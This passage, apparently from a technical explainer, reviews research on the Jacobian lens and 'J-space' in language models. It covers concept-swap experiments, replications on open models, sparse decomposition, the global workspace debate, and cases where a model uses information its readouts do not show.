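In the first two rows, inserting the same number gives different answers because the model has different steps left to do. The word "doubled" also comes from the lens, which suggests that the model combines "times" and "2" into one operation before applying it. However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in a form that the lens vectors don't capture.

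### One swap, many questions

If the model has one general representation of France, it should be able to use it to answer many kinds of question. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the France vector for the China vector on prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Unlike in the spider example, these prompts name the concept outright, and the experiment tests whether different later computations use the same vector.

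The full experiment covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four kinds of question in each and 12 swaps per kind, for a total of 192 trials. The new answer came first in 76 of them (40%), but the success rate varied widely by category. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes were with months and animals, mostly months.

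When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new one often rose in its ranking of possible answers. The researchers therefore doubled the strength of the change, and successes rose to 101 of 192. These extra successes are somewhat weaker evidence because a double-strength swap creates a state the model would probably never produce by itself. In the toy example, it turns two units of spider into minus two units of spider and four of ant.

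Swaps failed most often where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector, partly because the formula only exchanges the amounts already present. Number words had the weakest presence. The model may calculate with small numbers in an entirely different way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for words like "three", and the failed swaps don't distinguish between these possibilities.

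There is good evidence that one vector serves many purposes for countries, but the experiment found none for number words. Someone who relied on the lens for number words could easily miss what the model was doing.

### Is it the readable part that matters?

Nearly every test so far has changed the model along the lens's own vectors, so we don't know whether changing it along other directions would work just as well. The model might also store "China" along directions that the lens can't read.

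Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by building concept vectors without the lens and splitting each into two parts. For two-step questions, they collected prompts that hint at the same unspoken intermediate through different clues and ask different things about it. They averaged the model's states over these prompts and subtracted the average for all intermediates. The difference should represent what is distinctive about an intermediate such as China, regardless of how the prompt hints at it.

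They then approximated this concept vector as closely as they could with a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, using no negative weights. The J-space is their name for the set of all states that can be built from a few J-lens vectors in this way. The closest combination is the concept vector's J-space part, and the rest is the remainder. The J-space part usually made up only 10–15% of the vector's variance (roughly, its squared length).

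They did something similar for verbal report, in which the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. They took the model's state after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, made up just 6–7% of the variance. They rescaled all the changes to the same size so that neither part had an advantage from being larger.

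The table shows how often a swap succeeded. For verbal report, success means the new item entered the model's top five predictions. For two-step questions, the new answer had to rank first.

| What they swapped | Verbal report | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

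The J-space part did as well on two-step questions as the lens vectors, and more than twice as well as the much larger remainder. But the remainder's 28% is not negligible. The model may have a second route to the answer that uses the remainder directly, without the J-space. Or later layers might read France instead of China from the changed remainder, write France into the J-space, and continue from there as usual.

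The last row separates these explanations. The researchers ran the model once without any changes and recorded how strongly each relevant J-lens vector was present. Then they swapped the remainder again, while resetting those strengths to their recorded values so that France couldn't enter the J-space. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%. It should have stayed near 28% if the model had a separate route, so most of the remainder's effect had gone through the J-space.

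This rules out the idea that the remainder usually determines the answer on its own, but the remainder may still matter. Holding the J-space fixed keeps the original concept, China, in place there, and this may outweigh a weaker signal for France elsewhere. The remainder of an average also probably contains leftovers from the particular prompts that were averaged, which would dilute whatever useful information it has. The result is still the best evidence that the part of a concept that the lens can read matters most for these questions.

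### Are the tests circular?

The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on a model's output, so showing that changing these directions changes the output may seem circular.

Some of the evidence is close to circular. The definition of the lens implies that adding a word's vector to a state should make the model more likely to say that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) confirms this in 19 open language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector about halfway through the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of words at that depth but for 98.7% deeper in the model. This is a useful check that the lens's approximation holds in real models, but it doesn't show that the models reason with the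 vectors. The swaps in the verbal report test are only a little more informative, since success there also means that the model says the word whose vector the researchers added.

In the two-step questions, however, the model's answers go beyond what the definition implies. The definition implies that adding the ant vector makes "ant" more likely, but the model answers "6". It also gives different answers to different questions after the same swap of France for China. The researchers computed the vectors in advance from ordinary text, so they couldn't have fitted them to these questions.

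The same distinction matters for the split into two parts. The remainder is defined as what is left of a concept vector after removing the directions that make the model output particular words, so its failure to make the model output the concept's name is not very surprising. But the remainder also does much worse at changing the answers to two-step questions. This is a real finding, because the definition doesn't specify which directions the model uses to get from a country to its capital.

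### Does the intermediate already contain the answer?

Adding "ant" could produce "6" in a simpler way, without the model reasoning about ants. The vector for "ant" may overlap with the vector for "6", and the vector for "spider" with the vector for "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also replace some of the "8" with "6", and the model would just pass that answer along.

This worry is reasonable, because overlaps do have effects. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* also measures how adding one word's vector changes the probabilities of all the other words. These changes followed the overlaps between the vectors fairly closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. Shuffling the words reduced the correlation to at most 0.04.

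Gurnee and colleagues tested the explanation by also swapping the answers, 8 for 6, and comparing the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. If the intermediate swap worked only because of a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the spider before it has worked out the 8. Because this figure is a median over successful swaps, a hidden answer could still explain some cases.

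The arithmetic swaps are stronger evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. The vector for 63 might overlap with the vector for 133 or 70, but any overlap would be the same in both swaps. The answer depended on whether 63 replaced 21 or 42, so the model must have combined 63 with the rest of the calculation.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) turns this idea into a general test, using small models trained for the purpose. Researchers often copy part of a model's state from one prompt, the donor, into its run on another, the recipient. If the model then gives the donor's answer, it may have used the copied information in its reasoning, or the copied state may already have contained the finished answer. To distinguish these cases, the test uses prompts with three possible answers: one correct for the recipient, one correct for the donor, and one correct only if the donor's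 information is combined with the recipient's facts, which a model cannot produce by merely passing along a copied answer.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tests this more directly in models that process both images and text. Its questions lead from a first concept through an intermediate one to a final answer, and the experimenters excluded the answer's tokens when selecting which directions to change. Changing the first concept could still redirect the final answer, and changing the intermediate concept as well gave better control. Excluding the answer's tokens removes the most obvious way for the answer to be hidden in the changes, although the remaining vectors could still overlap with the excluded ones.

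### Could it be simple addition?

Even if the answer isn't hidden in the intermediate's vector, the model may not take two steps at all. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises this objection in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Anthropic published his review in a collection with commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

His example is a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vector for Paris may be close to the vector for France plus a general vector for "capital city". A model could then associate "champagne" with France, separately represent that the answer should be a capital, and add the two vectors to reach Paris, without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital.

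A toy example shows why an ordinary swap can't detect this. Let France be (1, 0, 0), China (0, 1, 0) and "capital city" (0, 0, 1). Let Paris be the sum of France and "capital city", (1, 0, 1), and Beijing the sum of China and "capital city", (0, 1, 1). A model that represents both clues, France and "capital city", is in the state (1, 0, 1), whose dot product is 2 with Paris and 1 with Beijing. Swapping France for China changes the state to (0, 1, 1) and reverses those scores, so the swap succeeds even though the model never looked up either capital.

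Swapping Paris for Beijing in this example gives the same state, (0, 1, 1). If models work by simple addition, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should therefore be about equally effective at the same layer. But in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate worked much better in a range of layers, so Nanda thinks simple addition is unlikely to explain Anthropic's results.

Nanda's own team got less clear results on Qwen 3.6 27B. For some prompts, the two swaps worked about equally well, but across all the two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. His team had to choose facts that Qwen could recall without writing out its reasoning, and many of these involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. That is plausible, but it means the Qwen results don't show that the model took two steps. The evidence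 for two-step recall comes mainly from Anthropic's models. Simple addition is least plausible as an explanation for arithmetic, since no fixed "double it and add seven" vector is likely to turn 63 into 133.

In other parts of Nanda's replication, swaps changed what Qwen reported thinking of, but only weakly. The multilingual swaps worked, and he couldn't explain them as mere changes to the predicted next word. The verse and arithmetic tests failed, as noted earlier, which is unfortunate because simple addition has the most trouble explaining those cases.

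### Results on other open models

Wang and Reid repeated many of Anthropic's experiments on the same Qwen model, and their success rates were similar:

| Experiment | Anthropic's models | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | 88% | 69% |
| Two-step questions | 54–70% | 52% |
| One swap, many questions | 40% | 42% |

The result for two-step questions is better than it looks, because Qwen answered only 63% of them correctly even without interference. But it doesn't settle Nanda's objection, since swaps would also succeed if the model were adding France to "capital city".

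They also removed concepts instead of replacing them. Qwen kept 72% of the answers it had previously got right when they deleted the direction for the concept a question was about, and all of them when they deleted the direction for an unrelated word. So the effect depends on which direction is removed, not just on disturbing the model. Most answers survived, which is consistent with Nanda's expectation that an imperfect lens vector will remove only part of a concept.

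One of Anthropic's results failed to replicate in Qwen. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might insert a thought into its activations, added a single J-lens vector while it read the prompt, and asked what it noticed. It named the inserted concept in most trials. In Wang and Reid's version, no inserted concept ranked higher than 173rd among Qwen's predictions. In Ouro, which is a tenth of Qwen's size, the inserted concept was the top prediction 31% of the time. Ouro, unlike Qwen, is trained to produce a readable prediction after each of its four passes, and Wang and Reid think this explains the difference. With only one model of each type, it is hard to be sure.

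A different problem in smaller models is that swaps may change too much. *JLence*, a reproduction that ran on a single laptop-class computer, swapped France for China in several models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. In the versions with 1.5, 7 and 9 billion parameters, the swap changed several facts about France at once, much as it did in Sonnet 4.5. As a control, the experimenter applied the same swap to a prompt about Germany, where it should have had no effect. It had almost none in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of Berlin fell from 48% to 0.8%, and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the top answer changed from Berlin (58%) to Beijing (72%). The swap there seems to have replaced any European country with China.

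This can happen because the pseudoinverse in the formula corrects for overlap between the two vectors being swapped, but not for overlap with a third. Suppose that France is (1, 0, 0), China is (0, 1, 0) and Germany is (0.8, 0, 0.6), so that France and Germany are similar. A state that contains only Germany then appears to contain 0.8 units of France. The swap moves these to China and produces (0, 0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.8 for China and only 0.36 for Germany. A successful swap can therefore show that the model uses a concept or something similar to it, without showing which.

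Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* is an online tool with ready-made lenses for 36 open models. Its developers found it easy to intervene too strongly on smaller models, and had to apply swaps at fewer layers to get the intended result. It is therefore important to report controls like the one with Germany, especially if an experimenter has tried several strengths and layers before finding a combination that works.

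Some failures on small models are weak evidence for or against the lens. When Wang and Reid tested one swap on many questions, Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, gave the new answer in only 13% of trials. But it could answer only 44% of those questions without the swap, and a swap can't redirect reasoning the model can't do. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, discussed earlier, didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps or try any swaps, so it leaves open whether GPT-2 has such steps.

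## How large the readable part is and whether it works as a shared workspace

In the swap experiments, the J-space part of a concept vector produced most of the effect on two-step questions, although it usually made up only 10–15% of the vector's variance. A complete state holds much more than one concept, and Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors account for a small part of it. They argue that the model uses this part as a shared workspace.

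The idea of a shared workspace comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness that goes back to the psychologist Bernard Baars. According to the theory, specialised processes in the brain mostly run separately and unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a store of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all those processes. If a language model had such a store, a lens that could read it would show most of the model's flexible reasoning, because that reasoning would have to pass through it.

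### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The J-space isn't a subspace, despite its name. A subspace is a set, such as a line or plane through the origin, that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each.

A model has more tokens than its vectors have coordinates, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the J-lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream. With enough of them, in positive or negative amounts, one could build any state at all, and calling a state "readable" would exclude nothing. The definition therefore rules out negative amounts and limits how many vectors can take part:

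J-space = all sums a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … in which no amount a is negative and at most k of them are above zero

Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, which contains all sums of nonnegative multiples of those vectors. The J-space is the union of all these cones.

Suppose the J-lens vectors are those from the first toy model, where Paris was (1, 0), France was (0, 1) and "the" was (−1, 0). If k is 1, the J-space is three rays that point right, up and left. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in it, but their sum (1, 1) isn't, so it isn't a subspace. If k is 2, the J-space is the upper half of the plane. It contains (1, 2), which is one unit of Paris plus two of France, but still not (0, −1), because no positive combination of these vectors points down.

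A limit of two excludes little in a plane. Gurnee and colleagues usually set the limit, k, to 25 or less in a space with thousands of dimensions, which excludes almost all of that space. They call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary.

Real states almost never lie exactly in the J-space. Like the concept vectors, each state splits into the nearest point in the J-space, called its J-space component, and a remainder. Adding J-lens vectors for more words or phrases could bring the nearest point closer but never move it farther away, so any measurement of the J-space's size depends on the vocabulary used.

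### Finding the active vectors

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens offers about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 25 vectors, far too many to check. Sparse decomposition avoids the search by choosing the vectors one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use a version called gradient pursuit. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), an outside study of open models, uses a close relative called matching pursuit, which works like this:

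1. Treat the whole state as unexplained.
2. Find the J-lens vector that has the largest dot product with the unexplained part, and add it to the list of active vectors.
3. Recalculate the amounts of all the active vectors together, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the state without any negative amounts.
4. Subtract this sum from the state to get the new unexplained part, and repeat from step 2 until the list has k vectors.

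In the earlier spider example, a readout of the state (2, 0, 5) showed some "ant" only because the ant vector, (0.6, 0.8, 0), overlaps with the spider vector, (1, 0, 0). Matching pursuit picks spider first and subtracts two units of it, leaving (0, 0, 5). The dot product of this remainder with ant is 0, so ant never becomes active. The J-space component is (2, 0, 0), which makes up 4/29, or 14%, of the state's squared length.

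The method keeps every vector it selects, so it may miss the best combination. Its selection is still less redundant than the top of a ranked list.

### Twenty-five vectors and a tenth of the variance

Adding vectors always allows a closer approximation, even if the vectors are meaningless, because some will point roughly the right way by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the J-lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions. They counted J-lens vectors as active until adding another improved the approximation less than adding another random direction. In Sonnet 4.5, the number of active vectors was near zero through the first third of the layers, then rose to a plateau with a median of about 25.

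They then measured the share of the states' variance explained by that many J-lens vectors and subtracted the share explained by the random directions. The difference did not exceed 10% at any of the five layers they tested. By this measure, most of the residual stream's content lies outside the J-space.

Some of the active vectors may not stand for concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* decomposed states in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.6 27B and found that the strongest vectors were a mixture of tokenizer noise and grammatical words such as "noun", "pronoun" and "verb". The paper also trained probes to recover which word fills which role. They did no better on the J-space component than on a random subspace of the same size, reaching 64.5% on the former and between 67.8% and 72.4% on the latter with the best settings.

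Gurnee and colleagues also estimated the J-space's size with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries of features don't depend on the lens. They passed each feature's direction through the J-lens to get a score for every token. If the direction is close to a few J-lens vectors, a few tokens score far above the rest, and the scores have high excess kurtosis. One feature that responds to limits and ranges, in phrases such as "strictly positive", had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the variable in a loop that counts down had an excess kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops.

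Some features score high only because they make the model write a particular word next. After the researchers excluded these, the share of features scoring above the threshold peaked at about 15%. Low-scoring features mostly involved syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

The 15% figure depends on the threshold and on how the autoencoder divides up the states, which Gurnee and colleagues say it does imperfectly. A feature for a concept with no single-token name could also score low. But the count and the variance measurement rest on different assumptions, and both suggest that the J-space is a small part of what the model represents.

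### Why a small share can matter

None of these figures is a measure of coverage. Suppose that a state is

h = 3u + v

where u and v are perpendicular and each has length 1. The squared length of h is 3² + 1² = 10, and v contributes 1 of this, or 10%. A neuron whose input weights point along v computes the dot product of h and v, which is 1. Doubling the u part leaves the result at 1, but removing v reduces it to 0. The neuron depends entirely on a tenth of the variance.

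A part's share of the variance measures how much of the state it takes up, but its importance depends on what later components do with it. Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers describes J-space patterns as smaller than other representations but causally involved in reasoning. The swap experiments support that causal role for two-step questions. But the other 90% could also matter, since a neuron could depend entirely on some small direction within it. The variance figure therefore can't show either that readouts capture only a tenth of a model's cognition or that the tenth of the variance they capture is the part that matters.

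### How many separate ideas fit

A model with 25 active vectors may be considering fewer than 25 ideas. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern form of global workspace theory, suspect in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the count is inflated because several tokens often describe facets of the same thing. They compare the count with the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, and think the J-space's contents may be closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of independent items.

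Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted how many list words were among the top 25 tokens of the J-lens readout at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and older words dropped out as new ones arrived. Only one or two were present at a single layer, so different layers can evidently hold different words at the same position.

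Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the single word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of a list from one category, it contained nearly all 80 words, including those the model hadn't read yet. A top-25 list at one layer can't hold 80 words, so this count depends on pooling about fourteen layers. When a list switched from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour. The model seems to represent the category, which the lens shows as many separate words. A long list of tokens can therefore come from one idea, and a word in it needn't be something the model has read or is about to write.

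A harder task takes up more of the workspace. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on something else, such as citrus fruits. The lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they asked the model to think about both citrus fruits and farm animals, the two topics appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. When they asked it to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the topic and the answer rarely shared a token. Where one was present, the other was also present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. The answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the text in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the arithmetic to do.

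These tests count only concepts that have their own token, so they may underestimate the capacity of whatever the J-space approximates. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, raise this concern in the same collection. They call a model's true workspace, if it has one, the W-space. It might contain concepts that may lack their own token, such as "sheepdog", or separate representations of a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The vocabulary also contains "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", which may all stand for one concept, so the J-lens may count some concepts several times and miss others.

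The model as a whole can also hold more than a single position can, so a readout at one position can miss an idea that the model stored a few words earlier and will retrieve later.

### The middle band of layers

Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space behaves like a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth. Before this band, the readouts are close to noise. At its start, they concentrate sharply on a few tokens, and the top word begins to persist from one token of the text to the next, as a topic or a plan would. In the last few layers, the top word changes from token to token again, and the lens's predictions of the next token improve steeply. The researchers call these final layers "motor" layers because they mainly prepare the output.

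The geometry of the J-lens vectors changes at about the same depths. For each layer, the researchers calculated the similarity between every pair of token vectors, then compared these similarity patterns across layers. The layers fell into three blocks, with patterns more alike within a block than between blocks.

All of these measurements use the lens, so the empty early layers could be its fault, as Yan and colleagues' error analysis suggests. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' starting vectors:

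(1 − α) × country B + α × country A

As α rose from 0 (pure B) to 1 (pure A), the state in early layers moved smoothly from its position for B to its position for A. From around 38% of the model's depth onward, the state stayed near its position for one country and then switched abruptly to its position for the other. When the mixture was most ambiguous, the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the rest.

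This is good evidence that something changes near the start of the band, but weaker evidence that the J-space is responsible. The rest of the state also becomes decisive by the middle of the band, though somewhat later and less sharply than the J-space component.

The three blocks are less clear in other models. Gurnee and colleagues say the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that measuring only 25 evenly spaced layers exaggerates their sharpness. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team found two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet 4.5 has one. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, consciousness researcher Erik Hoel cites an outside analysis of open models that used Anthropic's code and found no sharp division into three blocks. He cautions that this is an early result and not an exact replication. The 38% and 92%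 boundaries may not carry over to a new model, so anyone who uses a lens on one should measure where its readouts become informative.

### Do later components read from it?

Something is a shared workspace only if other parts of the model use its contents. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this use in the model's weights, starting with the MLP, the small network in each layer that processes one token's vector at a time. They fed the next layer's MLP a vector of length 1 in a single direction and measured the length of the output. The direction's gain is this output length divided by the typical output length for random directions.

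The gain of J-lens vectors was about 1 before the middle band, rose to roughly 10 within it, and fell again in the final layers. For comparison, the gain stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to.

A gain of 10 can reverse the proportions in a state. Suppose the MLP amplifies v in h = 3u + v ten times as much as u, and the two outputs are perpendicular. The outputs from v and u then have lengths in the ratio 10 to 3, so v makes up 10% of the input's squared length but 100/109, or 92%, of the output's. Real MLPs don't process the parts of a state independently, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the gain as a first approximation. But the example shows how later layers could depend heavily on a part with little variance.

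The same test also suggests that the lens misses something. Among SAE features, those most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, and early in the band their gain was higher than that of the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues think these features may be closer to the model's real workspace directions, since a feature doesn't have to correspond to a single token.

The researchers also looked at how information moves between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head moves its own selection of information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers scored each head on how strongly and how faithfully it passes on J-lens vectors. A faithful head turns the France vector into something closer to France than to other words. The top 1% of heads in the middle band, which they call broadcast heads, passed on J-lens vectors much better than the best heads for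 other kinds of direction passed on those directions. Rotating all the J-lens vectors together, which changes where they point but keeps their arrangement relative to each other, removed the effect.

The researchers then switched the broadcast heads off and compared the results with switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
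|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

Switching off the heads cut the model's success rate at reporting a thought inserted into its activations from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it. This is the strongest evidence that the heads matter for report. But most of the readout survived even at the worst-affected layers, so the model must compute much of the J-space's content at the position itself or move it there by other routes.

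Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence on broadcast heads inconclusive. The scores are averages, so each head may carry only part of the J-space, or carry it imperfectly. They also point out that the J-lens selects vectors for their effects on later outputs, which makes it less surprising that later components respond to them strongly. The weights show that many J-lens vectors are influential, but not that one mechanism distributes them all.

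### The dispute over the workspace analogy

Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space functions as a shared workspace: the model can report what is in it, change it when instructed, reason with it and use it for many different tasks, while much routine processing continues without it. They don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture. The model has no clearly separate specialised processors, and information moves through its layers in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace depends on loops. They also say that a model's workspace may include more than the J-space, in which case even a perfect reading of the J-space would miss some of the model's flexible reasoning.

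Tait concludes in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* that there is no workspace, because no single store sends information back to the layers that feed it. This is a reasonable objection to the name "workspace", but it matters less for how much of the model's cognition the readouts capture, because anything a layer adds to the residual stream is still available to all later layers.

Dehaene and Naccache see much closer parallels, including limited capacity and wide influence. Their main reservations are that the model has little activity of its own between inputs and that the paper hasn't fully demonstrated "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic added the test with mixed countries after Dehaene and Naccache wrote their first draft, and they accept that it partly addresses the second reservation. According to their theory, most processing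 in both brains and machines is unconscious, so even a lens that read the workspace perfectly would show only a small part of the computation.

Butlin and colleagues split the claim of a shared workspace into three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, which they think the paper strongly supports. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms for entering it and for influencing other processes. Butlin and colleagues see signs of this but aren't convinced. The third is that the stream also connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes, which the paper doesn't establish.

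Whether the readable representations form a single stream or only a set affects how far the results generalise. If all flexible reasoning passes through one stream, success with countries is some evidence that the lens will also work for legal arguments or plans. If the model makes different representations available by different mechanisms, each kind of content needs its own test. Swaps worked for countries but failed for number words, which is a reason for caution, although the lens may have had the wrong vectors for numbers.

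Hoel objects to the method. Anthropic found the J-space by looking for representations that lead to verbal output, and being available for report is also the usual sign of conscious access. In his view, the prediction and the evidence come from the same source, so the theory can't fail. He adds that only a boundary drawn after the fact separates the workspace from the output layers, since Gurnee and colleagues admit that their judgement was "somewhat post-hoc".

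This objection is a serious problem for using the J-space as evidence of consciousness, but it doesn't invalidate causal results such as the changed leg count, which go beyond what the definition of the lens implies. It does mean that the lens is limited as a measure of coverage. The lens selects representations by their tendency to produce words, so it can't show how many equally useful representations lack that tendency. Finding those requires a method that doesn't start from the vocabulary.

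Nanda finds the analogy the least interesting part of the paper and takes no strong position on it. He is persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" that stores intermediate results, and thinks this matters whether or not it resembles anything in the brain. He is less sure about the details of its structure, which may not generalise across models.

His argument for expecting such a space also predicts what the space will leave out. If many circuits produce and use the concept of basketball, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it, and a lens has a good chance of finding that direction. If only one circuit produces a piece of information and only one other uses it, a shared direction is unnecessary, so the information may travel in a form that no lens vector matches, even when the model's answer depends on it.

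## Computation that bypasses the readout

A model can use information that never appears in a readout, which lowers the lens's coverage. A readout can also show a word that has no effect on the model's current task, which lowers the lens's reliability. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports examples of both in Sonnet 4.5, mostly from experiments that keep the text the same and change only the task.

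### "Spanish" in the readout of a Spanish text

Gurnee and colleagues took eight short prose passages whose language was obvious but never named. For each passage they set four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. They then swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another language at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, the results were:

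| Task | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in the language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

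Across the eight passages, the named language and the answers that depended on it followed the swap in essentially every trial, but the continuations and the detection of inserted sentences hardly changed. Yet the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks. If "Spanish" appears while the model is continuing a passage, the model has identified the language, but it doesn't depend on that representation to keep writing in Spanish.

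The explainer *J-Space* suggests that the model has two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning, and that the swap disrupts only the second. A toy state with three coordinates shows how this could work. Suppose the lens reads the first coordinate as "Spanish" and the second as "French", but can't read the third, which is 1 in Spanish text and −1 in French text. A Spanish passage gives (1, 0, 1), and the swap exchanges the first two coordinates to give (0, 1, 1). A circuit that names the language by comparing the first two coordinates now outputs "French", while a circuit that uses the third coordinate to choose the next word continues in Spanish.

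The experiment doesn't establish that the real model has such a hidden coordinate. The swap covered the question, but the passage's Spanish words were still in the prompt, and attention can draw information from them each time the model writes a new word. The model may also be able to detect an inserted sentence without identifying either language, by noticing that neighbouring sentences don't match. Either way, the model can do both tasks without relying on the swapped vector.

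### A line width without a number

Some text has a line break every forty or fifty characters. To continue it in the same format, a model has to keep track of how long the lines are. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages of this kind and three tasks: continue the text, say how many characters a line has, or give only the first letter of that number. They also tried swapping every number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

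| Task | Numbers in the readout | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break at about the right column | No change |
| Give the number | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the number's first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern held across all eleven passages. The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, because there were no visible numbers to swap. More importantly, the model broke its lines correctly even though no number reached the top three of the readout anywhere in the prompt. The model must have had some measure of the line's length, but it didn't need the number 46, because a rough estimate of the remaining space is enough to decide where to break a line.

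When a question did require the number, the model represented it in a form the lens could read. The swaps then changed the answer, although swaps of number words had failed completely in the earlier test with many questions.

This makes it harder to tell with a lens what a model is keeping track of. If a researcher asks the model about the line width and then sees "46" in the readout, the number may be there only because of the question. The readout shows that the model can work out the width, but not that it was using the number before anyone asked.

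### Using a property without naming it

The same thing happens with grammar and style. Before showing the model a short passage, Gurnee and colleagues asked it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as the next word's part of speech. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict it, the model correctly answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" reached the top ten of the readout at any position. When the model was asked for the part of speech instead, words for "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage.

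They found similar results for past tense, British spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone. In every case the model predicted a word that fitted the property, so it was using the property whether or not the property's name appeared in the readout. For example, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour". These are single passages chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the readout misses a property the model is using.

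A question or instruction might change how the model represents the whole text, as well as adding a word to the readout. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured how strongly "python" appeared in the J-lens and also used a linear probe for Python code. They built the probe from the difference between the model's average states on real examples that were and weren't Python code, then removed the probe's J-space component (up to 25 J-lens vectors) so that it measured only a part of the state that the lens doesn't show.

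They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts in each of the four categories:

| Text | Property's name in the J-lens | Probe outside the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the property, but the model has to imagine it | Typically rises by several standard deviations | Stays within about one standard deviation of normal |
| Really has the property | Rises for some properties but not others | Rises by three to six standard deviations |

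Either measure can therefore be high while the other is low. When the model is told to imagine Python, "python" appears in the readout, but the rest of the model's state does not resemble its state when reading Python code. A real past-tense sentence raises the tense probe's score by six standard deviations while "past" still ranks low in the J-lens's list.

The instruction might still have changed parts of the state that the probe doesn't measure. But the result is a reason to interpret readouts carefully, because the word "python" may correctly name something the model is representing and still be a false description of the code in its input.

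### The same word at different layers

Whether the model needs a readable concept can also depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They used 63 prompts on which the model could do both.

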